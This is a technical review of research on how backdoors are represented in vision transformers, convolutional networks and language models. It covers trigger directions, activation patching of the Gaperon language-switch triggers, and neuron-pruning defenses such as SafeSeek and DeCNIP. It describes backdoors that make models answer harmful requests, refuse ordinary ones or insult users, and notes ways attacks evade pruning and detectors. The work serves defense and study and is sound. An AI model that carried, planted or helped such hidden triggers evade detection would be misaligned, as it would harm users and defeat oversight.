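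*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which describes those small networks, also reports signs of superposition in real ones, where many neurons respond to several unrelated features, especially in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 and in the first feed-forward layer of language models. The paper notes that the exact geometry in small networks may not carry over to large ones. This evidence concerns ordinary features, so it makes superposed triggers plausible but doesn't show that they exist.

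### What pruning costs in a 768-number stream

The structure of a transformer is a further reason to doubt that features match neurons. Apart from normalization steps, every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it through matrix multiplication. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged but put a different mixture of features in every coordinate. Little in training therefore favors giving a feature its own coordinate. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, the function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more meaningful.

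ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has a residual stream of 768 numbers. Suppose the trigger moves the stream along a direction r of length 1 with equal weight on all 768 coordinates. Each weight is then 1/√768, or about 0.036. If a defender sets k coordinates to zero, the share of the signal left along r is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} r_i^2 \;=\; 1-\frac{k}{768}$$

Halving the signal requires removing 384 coordinates, and cutting it to a tenth requires removing about 691. Projecting out the direction removes all of the signal and leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged.

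The same formula applies to the few-neurons view. If two coordinates hold 90% of the squared weight, pruning them removes 90% of the signal. Pruning a single neuron is itself a projection along a direction with all its weight on one coordinate.

Projection can also separate functions that share every neuron. Suppose the trigger changes four activations by (1, 1, 1, 1), and the evidence for "dog" is the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). Both patterns use all four neurons, so pruning any of them damages both. But the patterns are at right angles, so projecting out the trigger's pattern leaves the evidence for "dog" unchanged.

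### A test on 33 vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested this view on backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection. The main networks all use ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks and splits an image into square patches. Each patch has its own residual stream, and so does an extra class token that gathers information from the patches and is used to make the final prediction.

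The networks cover seven attacks and three shares of poisoned data, from 1% to 10%. Each attack uses relabeled images and a single target class. The reported averages include only the 33 networks in which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time.

For each layer l, Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs of images, x without the trigger and x_t with it, and averaged the differences between their activations:

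$$r^l=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{pair}}|}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)}\big(x_t^l-x^l\big)$$

This is the signed form of TAC, kept as a whole vector. One version uses only the class token, and another uses all the tokens joined together.

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether the direction causes the attack by adding it to the activations of clean images and subtracting it from those of triggered ones, a technique called steering. With the all-token version, adding the direction sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it returned 53.8% of triggered images to their true class. With the class token alone, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. They did not tune the steering strength, which often matters a great deal.

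Steering changes every image by the same amount, though the trigger may move some images further than others. Their second intervention removes whatever amount is present. They scaled the direction to length 1 and edited every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

For example, suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a component writes (5, 0). The part along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the edit, called weight orthogonalization, subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), and the component writes (3.2, −2.4) instead. The part along r̂ is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The edit does this for every input, so none of these matrices can write along r̂ any more.

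The table shows the averages in percent. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that the edited network classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Networks | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
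| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

The attack success rate fell below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of that dataset's 15.9% average. With 5% of the training data poisoned, Blend still worked 53.9% of the time after the edit. Blend mixes a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image, so different patches contain different parts of the trigger, and one direction may not cover them all. This is at most part of the reason, because the edit removed Blend on CIFAR-10.

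Recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly after the edit, was 17 points below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger, which distorts the image and makes it harder to recognize. The result for the BadNets network trained on CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoned data fits this explanation. Its trigger is a small patch, and after the edit the network classified 80.7% of triggered images correctly, close to its 81.8% on clean ones. TrojanNN also uses a patch, but its network classified only 55.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 81.6% of clean ones, even though the attack no longer worked. Testing a benign network on the same triggered images would show how much of that gap is due to distortion.

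### Patches and faint triggers travel differently

Steering one layer at a time shows which layers carry the trigger's signal. For attacks with a fixed trigger, such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Blend, the all-token direction works best in the earliest layers. There, the network has not yet moved information about the trigger between patches, and each patch represents its own piece of the trigger differently. Steering the class token has almost no effect in these layers. It begins to work in later layers, where its success rate usually rises sharply over two or three layers.

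WaNet, SSBA and Bpp change the whole image faintly, and their signal reaches the class token earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because each patch contains enough of the distortion for the network to detect it, whereas a fixed trigger needs detectors that depend on position. The timing was similar across datasets. For SSBA, steering the class token began to work at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two. BadNets and WaNet showed the same difference in two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S.

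Even with one direction per layer, a defender's chance of finding the backdoor depends on the layer. A defender who looks for a BadNets trigger in the class token of an early layer will find almost nothing, although the trigger is already visible in the patch tokens.

### Computing the direction requires the trigger

The main objection is that Karayalçin and colleagues had access to the trigger. They agree that a real defender would not, and present the direction as a way to diagnose backdoored networks rather than as a defense. The objection limits the method's usefulness, but it doesn't undermine the claim about how the network represents the trigger. Pruning by TAC, the best evidence for the few-neurons view, also depends on the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues did not test whether pruning the coordinates that respond most to the trigger would work as well as the projection in the same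 transformers.

Some evidence for the direction comes from a search that doesn't use the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues computed small perturbations that change a network's answer on clean images, then compared the resulting changes in activation with the trigger direction. For Bpp on CIFAR-100, the activation changes from perturbations that happened to produce the target class had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the trigger direction in a middle layer, compared with 0.23 for other perturbations. For WaNet, the values were 0.68 and −0.13. For BadNets, both were about 0.05, so the search found the direction only for Bpp and WaNet, which have faint triggers.

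They also built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. If training creates a shortcut from the trigger to the target class, early layers may already write along the weights that the final layer uses for that class. For each class i, with final-layer weights c_i, the detector adds up the unusually large overlaps in the first n layers:

$$s_i=\sum_{l\le n}\sum_j \big|c_i^{\top}W_l\big|_j\;\mathbb{1}\Big[\big|c_i^{\top}W_l\big|_j>t\Big]$$

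The bracketed condition keeps only values above a threshold t. The detector then subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all scores except the highest, or by t if t is larger. If the result is above 3, the detector flags the network as backdoored and identifies the likely target class.

The detector takes about a minute per network. It easily identified WaNet and Bpp for many choices of n and t, but SSBA was often borderline and TrojanNN gave no clear sign of a backdoor. This is consistent with the findings about depth, since patch triggers reach the class token late. Karayalçin and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls training could evade the detector fairly easily.

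### Directions in convolutional networks

Before this work on transformers, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for backdoors in feature space in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They wanted to detect triggers that change a whole image, such as a new style or a slight warp. Earlier methods missed these triggers because they searched for a small fixed patch. They reasoned that a trigger works regardless of what the image shows, so the features that represent it should be orthogonal to all the others.

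In ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors, they selected the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the attack. Most triggered images gave these neurons a similar overall activation, and clean images did not. Wang and colleagues describe the triggered images as lying on a hyperplane, a flat region of feature space:

$$H=\{a \mid m\odot a=m\odot t\}$$

Here a is the layer's activations, m a mask that selects neurons, and t the values those neurons take when the trigger is present.

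Their method, FeatureRE, searches for the mask without knowing the trigger. It trains a second network to alter clean images while adjusting the mask. The altered images must look like the originals and give the masked neurons nearly constant values that produce the target class. The mask must also stay small. To repair the backdoored network, the defender reverses the sign of the masked neurons' activations. With ten clean images per class, this cut the average ASR to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy, and FeatureRE distinguished backdoored networks from benign ones with 93% accuracy.

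FeatureRE combines the two views. Wang and colleagues argue in terms of orthogonal features, but their mask selects whole neurons, so in practice they look for a small set of neurons that the trigger controls. Features on separate neurons are always orthogonal, but a mask over neurons can't separate orthogonal features that share all their neurons, as in the four-neuron example.

A more recent method subtracts the backdoor direction from the activations while the network is running. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) estimated this direction in PreActResNet, a variant of ResNet, as the average difference between triggered and clean activations over 100 pairs of images. They tested subtraction at five points in the network against seven attacks. In over half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network, subtraction at the best point brought accuracy on triggered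 images to within 1% of clean accuracy. The worst result was for the IAD attack on traffic signs, where accuracy was 84.1% on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones. The best point depended mostly on the attack. WaNet, for instance, required subtraction in the middle of the network, and subtracting earlier had little effect.

This test and the 2025 comparison of pruning defenses both include BadNets, Blend, WaNet, IAD and Bpp. In the 2025 comparison, ANP left ASR low for most of the twelve attacks. So in closely related convolutional networks, deleting neurons and subtracting a direction can both stop the same kinds of attack. The two accounts are compatible if the direction has most of its weight on a few neurons.

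Ahlers and colleagues can also estimate the direction without knowing the trigger, using unpaired poisoned and clean images. Iwahana and colleagues try to reconstruct the trigger's effect on activations from clean data alone, then retrain the network to withstand it.

### Directions can be entangled too

Projecting out a direction weakens every feature that isn't at right angles to it. If a feature's cosine similarity with the removed direction is c, the share that remains is 1 − c². A similarity of 0.5 leaves 75%, as in the two-neuron example, and a similarity of 0.9 leaves 19%.

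Removing the direction is most likely to damage the network's representation of the target class. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that the average difference in the late layers of convolutional networks mainly raises the target class's score. If the direction partly represents the target class rather than the trigger, removing it should make that class harder to recognize.

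The appendix to the vision transformer study suggests that this happened. It lists recall, apparently the share of clean target-class images that the network recognizes. These are the results in percent for CIFAR-100 networks with 5% poisoned data:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Target-class recall before | Target-class recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 91 | 70 |
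| Blend | 99.5 | 53.9 | 81.9 | 92 | 81 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 75 | 14 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 82.8 | 89 | 74 |
| Bpp | 98.2 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 73 | 38 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 90 | 0 |

If that reading of the column is right, the edited TrojanNN network no longer recognized the target class at all. An ASR of zero then proves little, because a network that never predicts the target class can't predict it for triggered inputs either. Losing one class in a hundred also barely changes average accuracy. But the edit doesn't always do this much damage. On Tiny ImageNet, with 10% poisoned data, it cut TrojanNN's ASR to 0.8% while recall fell only from 92% to 88%.

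A backdoor direction can also overlap with directions the model uses for other functions. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) applied weight orthogonalization to language models, again with the trigger known. In one attack, the trigger made Gemma-3-4B answer any prompt with an insult. Projecting out the backdoor direction cut ASR to 5.5%, but the share of harmful responses to harmful prompts rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such prompts.

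Kim and colleagues therefore changed the edit. Let b be the backdoor direction and R a set of four refusal directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. They keep only the part of b that has no overlap with R and make the whole correction along that part:

$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W_{\text{new}}=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

In the earlier example, b is (0.6, 0.8) and a component writes (5, 0). Suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0). Ordinary projection gives (3.2, −2.4), which cuts the refusal signal from 5 to 3.2. The new edit gives (5, −3.75), which also has nothing along b but keeps the refusal signal at 5. It changes the output more than ordinary projection does, and it is impossible if b lies entirely in the span of the refusal directions.

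With this edit and a further correction for drift between layers, the attack success rate was 3% and harmful responses rose by 5.8 points. Kim and colleagues estimate a new direction for each layer they edit (12 to 34), so their "single direction" is one direction per layer. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for trigger features in language models.

### Whether one direction counts as localization

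One dimension out of 768 is as concentrated as a backdoor can be, if the count is in dimensions. The count in neurons could still be anything from 1 to 768. Karayalçin and colleagues don't report how the direction's weight is distributed, but anyone with the vector could estimate the number of coordinates that matter:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i r_i^4}$$

For a direction of length 1, this gives 768 if all weights are equal and 2 if two coordinates have equal weight and the rest have none. A value close to 2 would mean the few-neurons view also holds for these transformers. A value in the hundreds would mean the backdoor is simple but pruning coordinates is a poor way to remove it.

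A single direction is also less surprising in late layers than in early ones. All the attacks in the vision transformer study have one target class, so any trigger that works must change the final activations to raise that class's score. In early layers, before the network has formed its prediction, a single direction is stronger evidence that the network represents the trigger itself. The BadNets attack that turns each digit into the next one would be a harder test, because no single class direction could produce all ten answers.

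Treating a backdoor as a direction could help most against attacks that deliberately spread it across many channels. Grond defeated TAC-based pruning by evening out the channels' responses, but a projection works the same way whether 2 channels carry a pattern or 500 do. However, Grond's trigger consists of bird features, so its direction may lie close to the one the network uses for real birds, and removing it could stop the network from recognizing them. Karayalçin and colleagues did not test Grond, nor did they test Narcissus and Adap-Blend, the two poisoning attacks that best survived pruning.

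## Where triggers act inside language models

Kim and colleagues removed backdoor directions from language models without tracing which parts of a model detect the trigger and turn it into a response. Other researchers have tried to trace those parts, one component at a time. The trigger is usually a word or phrase, so the model has to detect its pieces, combine them and pass the result along before the answer changes. Each step could involve few neurons or many.

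Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Each position has its own residual stream. Attention heads can bring in information only from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part (the MLP) processes each position separately.

### Activation patching

Researchers usually find the components involved in a backdoor by activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. In the first, the prompt contains the trigger, and the experimenter records the activations. In the second, noise or other words replace the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive. The third run repeats the second, except that the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the one recorded in the first run. If the output moves toward the attacker's answer, that component carries some of the trigger's signal.

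Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a trigger that switches the output from English to French, and measured the movement as

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\%$$

where D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. Suppose D is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 without it. If patching one component raises D from −0.9 to 3.1, it recovers 4 of the 6.4 points, or about 63%.

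The reverse experiment, a form of ablation, starts from the run with the trigger and replaces one component's activation with the corrupted one to test whether the backdoor needs that component. The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a backdoor works only if all three words of its trigger are present, and a different head detects each word. Restoring one head's activation in the corrupted run doesn't bring back the backdoor behavior, because the other two words are still missing, but corrupting the same head's activation in the triggered run stops the attack.

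### A trigger that switches the language

The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. One group at the French institute Inria has published three studies of these backdoors that build on each other, so their results are not independent.

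The earliest of the three, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 English passages and compared each real trigger with ten fake ones, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens. It patched the residual stream layer by layer and found that the network assembles information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, that range ends at about the eighth layer.

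They then patched the attention heads individually, in two different experiments. To find "trigger heads", they compared runs with real and fake triggers. To find "language heads", they left out the trigger and compared prompts written in French, for example, with the same prompts in English. They took the ten strongest heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

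$$J=\frac{|H_{\text{trigger}}\cap H_{\text{language}}|}{|H_{\text{trigger}}\cup H_{\text{language}}|}$$

Across model sizes and languages, J was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that the two lists of ten heads shared three to six heads. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over the components that the model already uses to choose its output language.

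This supports the view that backdoor and normal function share components, but mainly for the backdoor's last steps. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads with the clearest overlap for French are in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. Some overlap there is likely no matter how the model recognizes the trigger, because the backdoor has to raise the scores of French words.

Lasnier and colleagues also ablated the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Without these heads, the models predicted German continuations worse, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, ablation made no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that it became a default. Another possibility is that other heads perform the same function. In either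 case, these two models did not need the heads identified by patching to continue in French, so pruning those heads would probably not have removed the French backdoor.

### From the trigger words to French output

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail, mostly with 100 prompts that end with the trigger. They describe three stages.

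In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position of the prompt. When Kulumba and colleagues patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, no head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the order of the nine tokens was scrambled, every head's effect was close to zero.

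The order of the trigger's three words matters much less than the order of the tokens within them. The trigger worked 99% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 70% of the time with the word order completely reversed. Kulumba and colleagues think that different heads may assemble different words and that the model then adds up the results, which would make word order mostly irrelevant as long as all three words are present.

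If so, the 3% figure doesn't show that pruning a single head would be harmless, because it measures what a head can restore alone, when the rest of the trigger is missing. A head could restore almost nothing and still be necessary, as in the example of the three word detectors. The result does show that no single early head carries the whole trigger.

In the second stage, the signal stays in the residual stream through the middle layers, and no single MLP there strengthens it. At each layer, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels text as French or English based on the residual stream. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer. But between about layers 17 and 26, they classified triggered prompts as English, even though the residual stream already contained the signal that would soon produce French.

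Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a part of activation space orthogonal to the model's usual representation of French. Their geometric evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because the average difference between French and English text doesn't give a stable direction in most of these layers. The probe result is more robust, and it shows that a defender who looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss this trigger.

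The third stage happens in the MLP of the last layer, which converts the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone recovered about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, about 22%. This contribution varied a lot between prompts, and switching off that attention didn't reliably stop the backdoor.

These percentages need not add up to 100%, because restoring an early step in a chain can also restore the later ones, so several components can each have a high score. Kulumba and colleagues patched the last MLP as a unit, so the 63% could come from a handful of its thousands of neurons or from most of them.

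### One position in the text

The French backdoor is completely localized only by position in the text, at the last token of the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the residual stream at that token with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. When the corruption was random noise, this removed the entire effect at every layer. When common English words replaced the trigger instead, it removed about 95% of the effect at the layers they tested.

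Part of this result follows from how language models work. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so the signal has to be there in the final layers. In the earliest layers, corrupting that position destroys the last piece of the trigger. The result is most informative for the middle layers, where attention heads could in principle fetch the signal again from another position, but apparently no other position holds a usable copy.

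The position is a poor target for a defender because the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream there also represent the rest of the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the residual stream at this position can make the model write nonsense. They judged this from a small set of outputs and did not measure the damage systematically, so it is unclear how much of its ability to write French the model would keep after a more careful edit.

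### Features that detect and features that control

The third Gaperon study tried to break the signal at this position into smaller pieces. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, which rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of learned directions:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j\,d_j$$

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, h_j is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at a time. Because a layer may store its features in superposition, a direction can separate a trigger from other features that use the same neurons. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. In the version that worked best, about 1% of the SAE's training data contained a trigger.

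They tested each feature in two ways. First they checked how well it detects the trigger. A good detector should be active on the trigger's last token but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate something into French. They scored this with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the feature's activations that occur on a trigger) and recall R (the share of triggers that activate it):

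$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The second test checked whether the feature controls the behavior. The ablation experiment replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the selected features, and counted how often the trigger still produced French. The steering experiment added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger and counted how often the model switched to French.

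At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features from attention, the MLP and the residual stream all detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1, but they differed sharply in how much they affected the output. In one run, an attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but steering produced French only 1% of the time and ablation had no effect. In the strongest run on the residual stream, ablating the selected features cut triggered French from 82% to 3%, and steering with one feature produced French 89% of the time. Ablating features in the same layer cut triggered German from 92% to zero.

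These are the best results from a search over many SAE settings, so a typical SAE would do worse. Antoun and colleagues measured the 82% rate after replacing the activations with the SAE's full reconstruction, which already weakens the backdoor somewhat. They excluded cases where the reconstruction alone lowered the rate below 50%, since ablation would have little left to remove.

The path that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests why a feature that detects the trigger perfectly can be useless for repairing the model. By layer 15, the heads in layers 3 to 7 have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream. Suppose that signal has a strength of 10 and the attention part of layer 15 adds 0.2 in response. A feature that represents the 0.2 is active whenever the trigger is present, but removing it leaves the signal of 10. Removing the corresponding feature from the residual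 stream removes everything that earlier layers have written along that feature's direction.

Features at the end of the network can reflect the result of the backdoor without controlling it. The best French feature in the residual stream after layer 31 was active on 95% of triggers, but its precision was 19%, and most of the tokens it promoted were common French words. When Antoun and colleagues ablated the selected features there, the rate of triggered French rose from 71% to 77%.

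In layer-by-layer tests, Antoun and colleagues could suppress the German backdoor by ablating features, but steering never produced German more than 1% of the time. The features were necessary for the triggered switch but could not cause it without the trigger. Less than 1% of Gaperon's training text was German, which may be why steering along one direction was not enough.

The distinction affects how to read studies that observe a model without intervening. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes heads whose attention shifts to the trigger's tokens in backdoored models, and finds that a gradient-based measure of importance shifts to the same tokens. This makes such heads promising detectors, but only an intervention can show whether the backdoor depends on them.

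### Sparse backdoors in fine-tuned models

Other studies locate backdoors in much smaller parts of a model. Most of them concern backdoors added by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such backdoors in individual attention heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating single heads in key layers of one model lowered ASR by 38% to 60%, a far larger effect than any early head had in Gaperon.

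In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for whole sets of components. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples each, a tenth of them poisoned, to plant three kinds of backdoor. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, another made it answer harmful ones, and the third made it misclassify news articles written as poetry.

*SafeSeek* attaches a mask value to every neuron and learns which neurons to switch off. The masked model has to behave like the original on clean inputs, and to treat a triggered input as if the trigger were absent. In simplified form, the search minimizes

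$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\alpha\,\ell\big(f_m(x),f(x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(f_m(\delta(x)),f(x)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\frac{\text{neurons switched off}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

where f is the backdoored model, f_m the masked one and δ(x) the input with the trigger. The last term favors switching off as few neurons as possible. The search used 100 examples for each backdoor, and it requires the real trigger.

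For the refusal backdoor in Llama, switching off 0.42% of neurons cut ASR from 100% to zero on the kind of data used for fine-tuning and to 0.4% on a different dataset. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. Across all six combinations of model and backdoor, the share of neurons switched off was between 0.08% and 0.42%. The weakest result was for the poetry trigger in Llama, where ASR remained at 15% on the kind of data used for fine-tuning and 30% on a different dataset.

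When Yu and colleagues masked attention heads instead of neurons, they had to mask 3.6% of Llama's heads, or about 37 of 1,024. That is also a fairly small share, but masking heads was less precise than masking neurons. The refusal backdoor still worked 7% of the time on familiar data and 14% on new data.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's general abilities. The ablations support this, since they barely changed the benchmark scores. But the set of neurons they found that can produce the refusal backdoor without the rest of the model was larger, at 1.7% of neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. By their figures, nearly all of these neurons also belong to the repaired model, which still does well on the benchmarks. The backdoor therefore depends on a few neurons that the model can do without and on many more that it shares with normal function.

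### DeCNIP

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about neurons in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, because their method, DeCNIP, is meant to find the backdoor neurons without being given the trigger. They tested it on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They report that the attack success rate fell by more than 95% relative to its original value after they changed about 0.1% of neurons.

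DeCNIP first searches for a substitute trigger. It puts three exclamation marks in front of harmful requests, then replaces the marks, one token at a time, with tokens that make the model's output distribution more like its output for harmless requests. In each round, it uses gradients to find candidate tokens, tries a batch of random substitutions, and keeps the best one. It accepts the result as a trigger if it makes the model answer enough of the harmful requests.

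The next step compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the substitute trigger, A_trig, and its average on harmful and harmless requests without it, A_normal. When both are positive, DeCNIP selects the neuron if

$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda$$

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the absolute threshold η is 1 and the relative threshold λ is 0.25. A neuron whose average rises from 4 to 5.5 passes both tests, because it gains 1.5, or 37.5%. A neuron whose average rises from 10 to 11.5 fails the second test, because it gains only 15%. In two of the three weight matrices of each MLP, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose average changes sign, provided the change is larger than η.

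Finally, it multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor α instead of setting them to zero. The paper's settings list α as 0.01, but its discussion of this choice recommends 0.1.

Li and colleagues used 50 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find the neurons and 712 other harmful prompts to measure the attack success rate (ASR). They counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labeled the answer unsafe and another confirmed that the answer followed the harmful instruction. They tested four ways of planting a backdoor, two of which edit the weights directly. The table shows percentages averaged over the four attacks. The last column shows results for a rival defense, which fine-tunes the model on examples of safe behavior.

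| Model | Neurons changed | ASR before | ASR after DeCNIP | ASR after safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.07–0.13 | 82.4 | 9.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.05–0.11 | 81.1 | 0.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.06–0.12 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.04–0.09 | 67.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07–0.10 | 64.6 | 0.01 | 3.1 |

Average ASR fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the substitute triggers and to 2.5% with the original ones. The appendix lists 2.1% instead of 0.01% for Qwen3-8B, which would make the relative reduction just under 95%. On the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, ASR fell from 57% to 7%.

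Li and colleagues measured side effects with MT-Bench (multi-turn conversation), HumanEval (programming problems), and 2,000 everyday instructions. The repaired models kept about 97% of their original performance. General-purpose pruning left an average attack success rate of 30% and often lowered these scores noticeably.

So changing a tiny share of neurons was enough to disable these backdoors. But the 0.1% figure is less informative than it looks, because Li and colleagues chose η and λ for each model to keep the share within what they considered a reasonable range. It can also amount to many neurons. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the three MLP matrices have about 836,000 outputs across all layers, so 0.1% is more than 800 neurons.

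The experiments with α suggest that the models also use these neurons for normal tasks. When α was very small, the attack stopped, but performance on all three utility tests fell sharply, which would not have happened if the neurons served only the backdoor. With an α of 0.1, ASR stayed low and the models kept nearly all of their performance. As with UNIT's limits on activations, the repair seems to work because it weakens shared neurons without removing them.

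It is also unclear whether the neurons are part of the backdoor. The substitute triggers are mostly strings of unrelated word fragments and code, and they don't resemble planted triggers such as "BadMagic". Such strings can sometimes get even a language model without a backdoor to answer harmful requests. DeCNIP may therefore have found neurons involved in refusing or accepting requests in general, and damping them may make the model refuse more readily whatever the trigger. Running the search on models without a backdoor would help show whether the neurons are specific to the backdoor.

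A preliminary experiment in the same paper offers some evidence for this. A backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 70% of 50 test prompts with the trigger "BadMagic", and to 32% with only the fragment "gic". The attack may have weakened the model's refusals in general, as well as linking them to a trigger. Li and colleagues also found that the trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request more like that of a harmless one. As with the language switch in Gaperon, the trigger seems to act on a decision the model already makes.

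### Why 3%, 63% and 0.1% can all be right

The Gaperon studies describe a signal that many attention heads assemble and a whole MLP layer uses, while *SafeSeek* and DeCNIP disable backdoors by changing less than half a percent of neurons. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Kulumba and colleagues mainly asked how much of the effect each component can restore, whereas *SafeSeek* and DeCNIP tested how little a defender has to change to stop the attack. A backdoor that works in a chain of steps can involve components throughout the network and still fail when one step does. *SafeSeek*'s objective rewards small sets of components, so it searches for the step that can be broken by changing the fewest.

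In Gaperon, early attention heads jointly build the French trigger's signal, which is concentrated in a few removable directions by layer 15. No single early head recovers more than 3% of the trigger's effect, but ablating selected features at layer 15 almost eliminates it.

The studies also count heads, MLP layers, neurons or SAE features, which differ greatly in size, so their percentages are not comparable. Even "neuron" has two meanings, since *SafeSeek* includes the outputs of the attention matrices and DeCNIP counts only those of the MLP. An SAE feature at layer 15 can have weight on any number of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates, so Antoun and colleagues' result supports the direction view but leaves open whether pruning a few neurons would stop the language switch. Running *SafeSeek*'s search on Gaperon with the known triggers would answer this directly.

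How a backdoor gets into a model may also matter. Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, while it was still forming its representations of French and German. Yu and colleagues added theirs to finished models with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that restricts each weight matrix to a low-rank change. This limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but even one direction can affect every neuron. LoRA might therefore make a backdoor simple without confining it to a few neurons. None of these studies planted the same backdoor in the same model both ways, so the effect of pretraining is still a guess.

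The triggered behaviors also differ. Writing French requires a large part of what a bilingual model has learned, whereas turning off a refusal may require only a small change to one decision. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing components, as the language triggers do, or need separate ones.

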